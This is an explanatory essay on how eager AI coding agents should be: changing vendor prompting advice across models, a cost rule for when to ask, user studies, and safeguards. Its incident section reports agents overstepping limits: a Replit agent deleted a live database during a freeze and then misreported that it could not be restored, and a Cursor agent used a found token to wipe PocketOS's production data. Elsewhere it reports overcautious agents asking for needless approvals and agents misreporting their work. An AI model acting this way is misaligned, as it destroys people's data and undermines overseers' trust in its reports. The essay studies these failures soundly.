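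A developer should therefore choose the effort level based on how thorough the job needs to be, and state the scope separately. The agent's wider reading at high effort is then useful, because it can find the same mistake in the password-reset code and report it without editing the file.

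## Whether instructions keep working when the model changes

Suppose a team has written a prompt that keeps its agent from doing more than it was asked, then switches to a new model without changing the prompt. The old instructions may work as before, add nothing, or restrain the agent too much, depending on how the new model behaves without them.

Models' default eagerness changes often. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have each advised developers to make one model more eager, a later one less eager, and a still later one more eager again.

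### How OpenAI's advice changed

In April 2025, OpenAI suggested reminding GPT-4.1 to keep going until it had resolved the user's request. GPT-5 gathered information so thoroughly that OpenAI's guide to it added prompts for making it search less. The guide also included another prompt telling the model to persist.

GPT-5.1 followed in November and used far fewer tokens on easy tasks. OpenAI found that it could be too brief to be complete and might end a long task early. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) therefore suggests telling the model to "be extremely biased for action". If a request is somewhat ambiguous, the agent should assume the user wants the change. If the user asks "should we do x?" and the agent's answer is yes, it should also do x.

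OpenAI's policy for GPT-5.6 has the opposite effect to its GPT-5.1 prompt. Suppose the user has read the agent's explanation of the login failure and asks, "Should we compare both times in UTC?" With the GPT-5.1 prompt, the agent answers yes and edits the login module, but with the GPT-5.6 policy it answers without editing anything, because the user asked for an answer. OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 as proactive and persistent on long tasks, so developers have more reason to restrain it than to encourage it.

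GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models would have made an assumption, and OpenAI again offers a prompt that tells the model to "bias towards action". The prompt lists steps the agent can take alone, such as working in a separate copy of the project, resolving conflicts between two versions of the code, and preparing a draft change for review. Another prompt tells Astra that it doesn't need permission for reversible tasks, reviews or fixes, and that it shouldn't add warnings or approval steps for hypothetical risks.

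| Model | Behavior OpenAI describes | Main advice on eagerness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | gathers a lot of context | limit the search, and add persistence if needed |
| GPT-5.1 | may stop before the work is complete | persist and favor action |
| GPT-5.5 | reads prompts literally and thoroughly | define success and when to stop |
| GPT-5.6 | proactive and persistent | define which requests authorize changes |
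| GPT-6 Astra | asks more questions | favor action, except for destructive or irreversible steps |

The GPT-5.1 and Astra prompts sound alike but correct different habits. GPT-5.1 tended to do too little work, while OpenAI designed Astra to consult the user more. Only the Astra prompt makes an exception for destructive steps. A developer who reused the GPT-5.1 prompt on Astra might stop it from asking some useful questions as well as needless ones.

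### How Anthropic's advice changed

In 2025, Anthropic told customers who liked the "above and beyond" behavior of earlier models that they might have to request it explicitly from Claude 4. Its example prompt, for an analytics dashboard, included an instruction to go beyond the basics.

The later models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 created extra files and added flexibility that nobody had requested, so Anthropic wrote a prompt against over-engineering. A developer who had put "go beyond the basics" in a system prompt for Claude 4 and kept it for Opus 4.6 would have been encouraging the behavior that the new prompt was meant to stop.

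Tool use also changed between models. Opus 4.6 explored so readily that Anthropic advised deleting lines like "If in doubt, use [tool]". Opus 4.8, however, tended to reason instead of calling tools, according to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*. Anthropic recommended raising the effort level or explaining when and why to use a tool, so a developer who had removed guidance for Opus 4.6 might have needed to put some back.

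The same happened with delegation, in which an agent starts helper agents for parts of a job. Opus 4.6 sometimes started a helper when a simple search would have been enough. Opus 4.8 used fewer helpers, and Opus 5 used them more readily again. An instruction to avoid helpers would have been useful on 4.6, mostly unnecessary on 4.8 and useful again on 5.

An instruction to verify work became wasteful because the model improved. Anthropic generally recommends asking Claude to check its answer before finishing, since this reliably catches errors. But Opus 5 already checks its work without being asked, so Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* advises developers to delete verification instructions written for earlier models, which saves tokens with no loss in quality. In the login example, Opus 5 might confirm the cause by rerunning the test in UTC, then start a helper to run it again because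 an old prompt requires a second check.

Anthropic's Fable models show how quickly the problem can switch between a model doing too much and doing too little. *Prompting Claude Fable 5* appeared in June 2026. *A New Tier Appeared Above Opus*, a blog post from the same week, described the prompt for that model as a brake rather than a throttle, because most of the official advice was about getting the model to do less. Fable 5.1 needed one instruction to finish the work and another to leave out extras.

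Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* describes several ways the model does too little. It sometimes ends a long task by listing the remaining work, offering to continue, or stopping at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout. Agents running it may also ask for approvals they don't need or hold back routine work, which Anthropic treats as caution that builds up. A coding agent may report nearby problems without fixing them, and Anthropic's remedy is to specify who owns the code. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, sometimes fixed nearby code without being asked. If an instruction against doing so stays in the prompt, it could make Fable 5.2 more restrained than the team wants.

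Anthropic revises its own prompts for the same reason. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares leaked copies of Claude's system prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The older prompt had long rules against bullet points and bold text, while the newer one allows lists when the content is complicated enough to need them. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 already uses less formatting than earlier models, so the old rules could have removed structure that readers needed. Instructions about eagerness can become outdated in the same way.

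Neither company publishes rates for most of these behaviors, so readers can't tell from the guides how far each default moved. Some of the advice may also reflect the most common customer complaints.

Existing prompts sometimes keep working when the model changes. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 performs well with prompts written for Opus 4.8, and expects prompts for Fable 5 to work on Fable 5.1 without changes. OpenAI was more cautious about GPT-5.5 and told developers not to simply swap it in for GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4, but to retune their prompts as they would for a new family of models. But performance is usually measured by whether the agent completes the task, and an agent can do that while asking more questions or changing more files than before.

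### Why the same prompt can overcorrect

An instruction about eagerness usually adds to what the model would do anyway. A simple formula shows how this can go wrong:

> eagerness = default + push from the instruction × how closely the model follows it

An agent's eagerness can be rated from 0, where it asks before every step, to 10, where it fixes whatever it finds. If a user writes "fix the login test" and wants about a 5, the agent should correct the faulty comparison without asking, and report other problems without fixing them.

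The next table compares two models that follow instructions equally closely but have opposite defaults. The numbers are invented.

| Prompt | Hesitant model, default 2 | Eager model, default 7 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 2: finds the line and asks whether to correct it | 7: corrects it and the same mistake in the password-reset code |
| "Be biased toward action." (+3) | 5: corrects the line and reports the other mistake | 10: also replaces the date library and edits a settings file |
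| "Be cautious about making changes." (−2) | 0: asks before running the test | 5: corrects the line and reports the other mistake |

Each instruction suits one model and makes the other worse. The team had good reason to write "Be biased toward action", because it fixed a real problem on the hesitant model. After the switch to the other model, the same line makes the agent rewrite code that nobody mentioned. Deleting the line would be better, and replacing it with the cautious instruction would be better still.

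By the same formula, a prompt can overcorrect even when the model's default hasn't changed. If a new version of the hesitant model follows instructions twice as closely, the push of 3 becomes 6 and the agent ends up at 8. Something like this seems to have happened with Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which overused tools under emphatic prompts. Anthropic describes both as more responsive to the system prompt than earlier models.

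A better model can look worse because it follows an old instruction more closely. Opus 4.8 is better at finding bugs than its predecessors, but it may report fewer in a code review if the prompt contains "be conservative" or "don't nitpick". It may investigate just as thoroughly and identify the bugs, then leave out those it rates as too minor. An older model that followed the instruction less closely would have reported more of them. Anthropic suggests using a concrete threshold instead, such as reporting any bug that could cause incorrect behavior, a failed test or a misleading result.

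A new model can also follow an instruction less closely than earlier models did. With some earlier Claude models, developers can reduce thinking by telling the model to respond directly when in doubt. Anthropic found that a similar instruction didn't stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort and above, and recommends lowering the effort level instead. An old instruction can even make a model refuse a request, which Opus 5 may do if the prompt asks it to write out its reasoning word for word.

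### Which instructions carry over

The formula fits instructions that push a model in some direction, such as "be thorough", "be conservative" or "favor action". Other instructions specify the behavior itself. For example, the login prompt tells the agent to explain the cause and not edit the project's files when the user asks why something happens. If the hesitant and eager models both obey it, neither edits the files, regardless of how eager each was by default.

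Tests that gave several models the same wording partly support this distinction. Zhu and colleagues' request to preserve the original code and Lim and Neo's rule about protected files each changed behavior in the same direction on models from different companies, though not equally well.

General encouragement gave less consistent results. In *Unfinished-Bench*, with the same instructions to finish the task, GLM 5.3 almost never broke a rule it found in a document, while gpt-oss-120b usually did. Part of that gap surely existed without the instructions, but a team that tested the wording only on GLM 5.3 would have badly misjudged how safe the wording was.

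These experiments compared different models side by side. A more direct way to test an upgrade would be to tune a prompt on one model, run it on the successor, and compare the results with those from a prompt written for the successor from the start. The test would also need to count needless questions and unrequested changes, because the successor could complete the same number of tasks with either prompt.

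A specific rule can become redundant without doing harm. OpenAI's written confirmation policy prevented many of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures in workplace software. It made little difference to Astra's overall failure rate, but keeping it has little downside. The old verification rule on Opus 5 does have a downside, because the agent uses tokens following it every time.

Specific rules can also become too strict. Claude Code's system prompt used to limit code comments to one short line. Anthropic admits that this was wrong for some requests, such as when complicated code needed a longer explanation, but it accepted the tradeoff because older models wrote so many incorrect comments. The current prompt tells Claude to "write code that reads like the surrounding code". This wording should last longer because it bases the number of comments on the project rather than on one model's faults.

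OpenAI gives similar advice for GPT-5.5. It recommends using words like "always" and "never" only for requirements that must not vary, such as safety rules and actions the agent must never take. For judgment calls, such as when to search, ask or keep working, it recommends rules that help the model decide.

Even a well-chosen rule may apply to fewer cases on a new model. Opus 4.8 follows instructions literally, especially at low effort, and doesn't extend a rule from one item to another. If told "don't edit the login module until the team agrees", an earlier model might also have waited to edit the password-reset code. With Opus 4.8, the instruction needs to name both if the developer wants both covered.

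### Old instructions in other files

An agent can still receive old instructions after a developer writes a new system prompt, because the harness may also load instructions from files. Many projects contain an AGENTS.md file with standing instructions for coding agents, and Claude Code reads a similar file called CLAUDE.md. Skill files can contain old instructions too.

OpenAI warns that Astra can be more sensitive than earlier models to instructions in these files, and strongly recommends auditing every file the model can read. Anthropic similarly warns about Fable 5, in documentation quoted by gentic.news, that skills written for earlier models "are often too prescriptive" and can make the output worse. gentic.news recommends keeping strict commands only where they protect money, prevent deletions or concern identity.

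Suppose the login project's AGENTS.md contains the line "Get a maintainer's approval before touching authentication code". A colleague added it a year ago, after an eager agent rewrote half the module. Later agents often ignored it, and everyone forgot about it. When a user then asks Astra to fix the login test, Astra finds the faulty comparison, stops, and asks for a maintainer's approval.

If the user concludes that Astra is too timid, they might add a prompt telling it to favor action, which would conflict with the old line still in place. It is more useful here to have the model quote the line that made it stop, as OpenAI suggests. OpenAI also has the model separate what a file explicitly requires from its own interpretation. Astra might, for instance, have taken "touching" to include running the test, which the colleague never intended.

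After finding the line, the team still has to decide whether to keep the rule. If a maintainer should approve changes to login code, Astra was right to stop and the earlier agents were wrong to continue. OpenAI's other remedy, giving the user's explicit instructions priority over a skill's, doesn't resolve this case. "Fix the login test" doesn't mention approval, so it doesn't clearly contradict the file. And if the user did say "skip the approval", a team that wants the rule wouldn't want that instruction to override it.

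Sensitivity to rules in files may also make agents safer. The models in *Unfinished-Bench* often broke valid rules because the rules appeared in internal documents rather than in the user's request. Astra wasn't in that test, but a model that is more sensitive to written rules should follow more of them, both valid and outdated.

To audit its instructions, a team could sort them by purpose. Some state facts, such as where the tests are. Some set limits that apply to any agent, such as leaving customer data alone. Others correct a habit of an earlier model, such as "don't stop after making a plan". Facts and limits should stay as long as they still apply. The team should remove each correction to test whether it is still needed. A short note on why each correction was added, such as "added because GPT-5.1 stopped before running the tests", would make the next audit much quicker.

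Anthropic suggests keeping CLAUDE.md short and using most of it for project pitfalls that Claude couldn't discover from the files. Such notes depend little on which model is used.

Old instructions can also come from the agent itself. Claude Code now saves memories from its work automatically, and one might record that a user wanted to approve a login change. If later sessions treat that as a general rule, the agent could ask about every login change. For this reason, some of Anthropic's recommendations for Fable 5.2 involve removing lines from agents' notes and rules.

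### What retuning costs

Anthropic's documentation links to nine prompting guides for its recent models. Anthropic tells developers to assume that a technique which names a model was measured on that model, and to test it before using it on another. It also lists initiative and scope among the ways Claude Sonnet 5.5 differs from Sonnet 5, so eagerness can differ even within one product line. OpenAI's GPT-6 guide covers several models, but its prompts address behavior observed in Astra, so developers have to check whether they suit the others.

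For GPT-5.6, OpenAI recommends starting with a prompt that works, removing one group of instructions at a time, and rerunning the same tests after each removal. If a prompt has ten groups and the team runs 40 tasks three times after each removal, that makes 1,200 runs. They would cost $540 at 45 cents each, the medium-effort cost in the earlier invented sweep. A person who spends two minutes checking each run for unrequested changes would need 40 hours.

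The review therefore takes the most work, but a team that looks only at success scores could miss the effect the instruction was meant to have. Even a careful review can miss rare failures, so a team shouldn't remove a rule against deleting files just because nothing went wrong in 120 runs without it.

OpenAI has a skill that lets Codex update a project for a new model family, and Anthropic added a command to Claude Code that trims skills and CLAUDE.md files. These tools can find duplicate instructions quickly, but they are less likely to detect that a strange-looking line about login code was added because of an accident, unless somebody wrote down the reason.

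New wording may also take time to reach agents that are already working. Fable 5.2's service checks that the earlier part of a conversation hasn't changed, so a request can fail if a developer edits the system prompt and then resumes a stored conversation. Anthropic advises using revised prompts only in new conversations, or adding the new instruction to the latest turn.

Staying on the old model postpones all of this work, but not forever. Anthropic has already retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms.

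### Whether shorter prompts solve the problem

An instruction is arguably a poor control if its effect changes with each new model. Effort levels have the same problem, since a given level means different amounts of work on different models. Hard limits mostly avoid it. A sandbox that blocks writing to the login module works the same way with a hesitant model and an eager one, although the eager one may be blocked more often.

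A common argument is that newer models need fewer instructions, so there is less to retune. OpenAI told developers moving to GPT-5.5 to start with the smallest prompt that still worked. Old prompts often spelled out each step because earlier models needed help staying on track, and on GPT-5.5 those details could add noise or lead to mechanical answers. *Getting the most out of Opus 5.5 in Claude and Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) similarly advises users to delete lines like "think carefully", because Opus 5.5 already thinks before every reply, and instead to state what "done" looks like and when the model should stop and ask.

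In OpenAI's sample of internal coding tests, the leaner system prompts that raised scores also cut costs by 33 to 67%.

This reply is stronger for instructions about method than for instructions about eagerness. Models have become better at planning searches and choosing tools, so developers can often delete the old directions. There is no similar trend toward one correct level of initiative, because a product that edits drafts and a product that edits live systems need different levels. The vendors' sample instructions about when to act haven't been getting shorter, either. OpenAI's policy for GPT-5.6 takes about 60 words, its three initiative prompts for Astra total about 280, and Anthropic's two-part prompt for Fable 5.1 runs to roughly 500, though developers don't have to use all of that text.

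A team can make a model change less disruptive by splitting its instructions into two blocks. One contains facts about the job and firm limits, such as who approves login changes. The other contains only the nudges that the current model needs, with the model's name at the top. When the model changes, the team first runs its tests without the second block, then adds back only the lines that fix a problem that remains.

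## Who should choose how eager an agent is

A team that retunes its prompt for each new model is choosing how eager its agent should be. It could instead keep the behavior the model's maker trained, or let each user decide. But the maker hasn't seen the project, and the user may not know what the agent can access. A mistake can also hurt people who had no say in the choice, such as the customers whose records the agent handles.

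### Why the maker might choose

Some users will never choose how eager their agent is, so somebody has to choose for them. Unless the company behind the product has set careful limits, most of their protection comes from the model's trained default.

The maker has a better reason to step in when an agent's mistakes can harm third parties. Suppose a shop owner turns off confirmations because they slow his agent down, and the agent emails 3,000 customers the wrong price. The setting saves the owner a few minutes a day, but his customers share the harm from the error. He will therefore tend to make the agent more eager than would suit everyone affected. A default that he can't switch off completely would correct for that.

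Hardly anyone argues that model makers should fix eagerness for everybody. OpenAI's and Anthropic's practices suggest that they partly support this view, since both train a default and OpenAI keeps some rules that no developer can override. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic also writes that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and it encourages other model makers to do the same.

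### Why developers and users might choose

A fixed default suits some people badly. A programmer working on a throwaway copy of the login project wants the agent to try things without asking, because every question wastes time. A programmer at a bank may want to see each change first. The agent's maker can't tell them apart, since both might type the same request.

OpenAI mostly acts on this view without arguing for it. It publishes prompts that make GPT-6 Astra more independent and tells developers to adjust them to the level of autonomy their application needs. Anthropic does argue for it, at least when opposing regulations that would require people to approve every action. It thinks such rules would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that what matters is whether a person can monitor the agent and intervene. The same reasoning is an argument against model makers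 building such a requirement into their models.

### A rule for when to ask

Both views treat eagerness as a level that somebody sets, but whether an agent should ask depends on what it is about to do. If it goes ahead on a guess, it risks a loss. If it asks, it uses up some of the user's time whether or not the guess was right. Comparing the average cost of each gives a simple rule:

> ask if chance of a wrong guess × loss from a wrong guess > cost of interrupting

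Suppose an interruption takes 2 minutes of the user's time. The agent is about to correct the login comparison, and there is a 5% chance that the user wanted it done differently, which would mean 10 minutes of rework. The expected rework is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 minutes, which is less than the 2 minutes for an interruption, so the agent should proceed.

Later, the same agent is about to delete an old-looking folder. There is a 1% chance that the folder holds the only copy of 100 hours (6,000 minutes) of work. The expected loss is 0.01 × 6,000 = 60 minutes, so the agent should ask first.

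The agent should ask about the folder, even though it is more confident about the folder than about the comparison. When 10 minutes are at stake, asking is worthwhile only if the agent's guess has more than a 20% chance of being wrong, but when 100 hours are at stake, a 1 in 3,000 chance is enough.

Now suppose this user's agent makes 50 small edits and one such deletion in a day:

| Policy | Calculation | Expected cost |
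|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 50 × 0.5 + 60 | 85 minutes |
| Always ask | 51 × 2 | 102 minutes |
| Ask only before the deletion | 50 × 0.5 + 2 | 27 minutes |

No single level of eagerness is right, even for one user. A slider from "never ask" to "always ask" would not produce the best policy unless it also distinguished between actions.

OpenAI describes a similar but simpler test for Astra, which asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. That description leaves out the delay and interruption a question causes. For example, a variable's name also changes the outcome, but few users want to be asked about it.

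The time lost by interrupting depends on the user. If the user has gone home and the agent can't continue without an answer, asking a question may lose eight hours. Under the rule, the agent should then delete the folder, because 60 minutes is less than 480. This bad result comes from considering only two options, deleting and asking. The agent could also leave the folder alone, note what it found and carry on with other work.

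Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) recommends a similar approach. Before the work starts, the user has Claude interview them, prioritizing questions whose answers would change the design. If Claude later has to depart from the plan, it takes the conservative option, logs it and keeps going. Most of the questions then come while the user is still at the desk and an interruption causes little delay.

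Even with better timing, the rule relies on the agent to estimate both the chance and the loss, and an agent about to make a serious mistake has probably misjudged at least one of them.

Asking also helps only if the user pays attention to the question. If the user would catch one wrong deletion in 50, asking prevents 1.2 of the 60 minutes of expected loss, which is less than the 2 minutes the question takes. Questions about trivial edits wear out the user's attention, which is another reason to avoid them.

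### How users differ

Anthropic's study covers Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026. Users approve each action by default but can switch to automatic approval. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this rose to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions.

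Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, with beginners checking each step beforehand and experienced users watching the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasizes instead that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the data, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but 91% of experienced users' turns still ran without an interruption.

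We can't tell from these figures whether experienced users correct the agent more often overall. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one before it runs, so they have less need to interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions also probably liked the tool from the start, so some of the difference may not come from experience.

Still, the figures support both sides. Beginners kept at least some manual approval about 80% of the time, so whoever chose Claude Code's default in effect chose for most of them. But many users moved away from that default once they knew the tool, and they would have been frustrated if its maker hadn't let them change it.

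In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to clarify vague requests (13%) and to get approval (11%). Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing context or a correction (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. This roughly fits the rule if wrong guesses are more likely and have worse consequences on hard tasks. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments, and the study didn't measure how many of Claude's questions were worth the interruption.

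### What users complain about

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked for moments when programmers corrected an agent or objected to what it did. They used a model to search 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 software projects and found 16,118 such episodes. These are the percentages for the four categories that matter most here, and one episode can belong to several:

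| What the agent did | All sessions | In a code editor | On the command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a limit the programmer had stated | 38.3 | 32.3 | 49.5 |
| Misread what the programmer wanted | 27.0 | 28.4 | 24.3 |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6 | 20.4 | 26.7 |
| Went beyond the request on its own | 10.2 | 11.5 | 7.8 |

Programmers complained of both too much and too little eagerness. Some agents treated a question as permission to change the code, or turned a narrow task into a redesign. Others kept asking for confirmation after the programmer had told them not to. Tang and colleagues don't report a separate share for needless questions. Their method would miss most of them because it relies on users objecting, and a user who types "yes" and moves on hasn't objected.

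In the largest category, 38.3% of the episodes, the agent broke a limit the user had stated. So letting users choose how eager an agent is does little unless the maker has trained the model to respect their choice or software enforces it.

The misreadings offer some support for having agents ask more questions. In 44% of them, or about 12% of all episodes, the programmer had left out something important and the agent filled the gap wrongly. A question might have helped in many of these cases. But the study doesn't count how often agents filled such gaps correctly, so it can't show whether asking would usually have been worth it.

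In 90.5% of the episodes in which an agent made a mistake, the programmer lost only effort and trust, and in another 8.4% the agent did damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse, as when an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work. That is about one in 1,900 sessions. At that rate, a company whose staff run 1,000 sessions a week would have one roughly every two weeks.

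This estimate is rough. The model's severity labels matched the experts' only 64% of the time, and programmers who make their logs public aren't typical. The sessions also end in April 2026, before any of the GPT-6 or Fable models.

### Two lost databases

Qu and colleagues cite two losses as evidence that overeager agents already do damage. In both cases, somebody had told the agent to be careful, so the cases are useful for examining who could have prevented each loss.

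In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, which also hosts the apps its agent builds. Fortune (2025) reports that he had declared a freeze on all changes. The agent still deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then told him he couldn't restore an earlier version, but he recovered the data himself.

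Lemkin had made his preference very clear. According to SaaStr, the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters, but Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. SaaStr also admits that it made a mistake by never considering that the test and live versions of its app might share one database. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a way to roll back database changes. Even so, the agent's false answer nearly stopped Lemkin from recovering anything.

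Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate databases for testing and live use, better recovery tools and a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr believes that separate databases would have prevented the loss, but doubts that the planning mode enforces a freeze.

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes how the company lost its live database in April 2026:

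1. A Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in staging, a separate setup for testing. It found that some login credentials didn't match.
2. The agent set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created this token to manage its web addresses.
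4. It sent Railway a single command. Nine seconds later, the live database and the backups stored with it were gone.

The next morning, customers arrived to pick up their cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway recovered the data a few days later. Tom's Hardware had not seen a statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it published the article.

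Crane blames Cursor and Railway, and leaves the model's responsibility for another time. He says that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by task or environment. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that Railway already offered tokens with narrower access, but its process for creating a token didn't make it obvious which kind to pick.

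Both agents wrote apologetic explanations afterward, but these are poor evidence of why they acted. The rule that the PocketOS agent quoted is still useful, because Crane says it matches Cursor's published prompt. It prohibits destructive "git commands", meaning commands to the tool that stores a project's history, and deleting a storage volume isn't a git command. An agent that followed only the wording could have treated the deletion as allowed, though Crane says his project also had its own safety rules.

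The following table lists what each party could have done:

| Party | Replit case | PocketOS case |
|---|---|---|
| Model's maker | train the model to obey a freeze | train the model to ask before deleting, and not to use access that nobody gave it |
| Agent product's maker | Replit: keep test and live data apart | Cursor: require approval for the command |
| Hosting company | Replit again | Railway: delay deletions and make tokens narrow by default |
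| Business using the agent | check what the agent could reach | keep the token out of the agent's reach and recent backups elsewhere |
| People who relied on the data | nothing | nothing |

The measures outside the model are the most dependable. If test data had been kept in a separate database, the Replit agent would have deleted only that data, even after ignoring all eleven warnings. Better training would have made both losses less likely but not impossible, since even the later Mythos Preview occasionally failed Anthropic's test of destructive actions.

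The PocketOS agent would also have stopped if it had been less sure of what it knew. It explained that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If it was 99.9% sure of this and the live data was worth 1,000 hours of work, the expected loss was still 0.001 × 60,000 minutes = 60 minutes, far more time than a question would have taken.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* lists PocketOS as both the company that deployed the agent and a victim, and lists the car rental companies only as victims. The rental companies couldn't have lowered the agent's eagerness, and they probably didn't know there was an agent.

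Similar accidents have continued. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

### A fixed floor with freedom above it

Under one compromise, the maker would train the agent to keep a minimum of caution about actions that are irreversible or could harm third parties, and no general instruction such as "favor action" could remove it. Developers and users would control everything else, including how long the agent works, how widely it searches and how often it asks about ordinary edits.

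The rule for asking supports this division. When 10 minutes are at stake, the right choice depends on how much an interruption bothers this particular user, which the maker can't know. When 100 hours are at stake, asking is right for almost any user and level of confidence, so the maker needs to know very little about either.

OpenAI comes close to this proposal, because its models follow OpenAI's policy for high-risk computer actions as well as the developer's. The exception for destructive steps in its Astra prompts is weaker, because a developer could delete it from the prompt.

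Crane explicitly argues for a floor, but he wants it in software. He thinks a destructive operation should require a confirmation that the agent can't complete by itself, and that a system prompt should never be the only safeguard. A software floor would protect PocketOS from any model, however it was trained, but it protects only the systems whose owners have installed it. A floor trained into the model applies wherever the model is used, so there is a good case for having both.

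Cursor's Auto-review mode puts a check of this kind in the harness. Lists of permitted commands and a sandbox handle most actions, and a separate classifier judges the rest. Cursor reports that the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. The agent receives an explanation and can often find a safer way to continue, so only about 7% of chats are interrupted at all. These figures suggest that a floor doesn't have to be annoying, but they don't show how many harmful actions the classifier let through.

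A floor on caution would be harder to define than to enforce, because an irreversible action can be what the user wants. Anthropic classified 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent whose job is to answer customers can't stop before every message. The floor would have to allow specific actions approved in advance, such as "send order confirmations", without letting a general instruction to be bold override it.

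The business that deploys the agent should be the one to permit actions that affect customers, since it has obligations to them and can limit what the agent can access. A user can accept a risk to their own files, but an employee in a hurry shouldn't be able to accept one on behalf of several car rental companies. The user would still decide what each task covers, which neither the business nor the maker can know in advance.

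The agent also has to recognize an irreversible action. At Railway, customers could undo a deletion for 48 hours if they made it from the dashboard, but a deletion made through the API took effect immediately. The PocketOS agent used the API and assumed that it was deleting test data. A floor that applied only when the agent believed the harm was permanent would not have stopped it. The floor should apply unless the agent has checked that the action is reversible.

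Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its programming interface. An agent can still make the same wrong guess and send the same command, but its owner now has two days to notice and undo the command.
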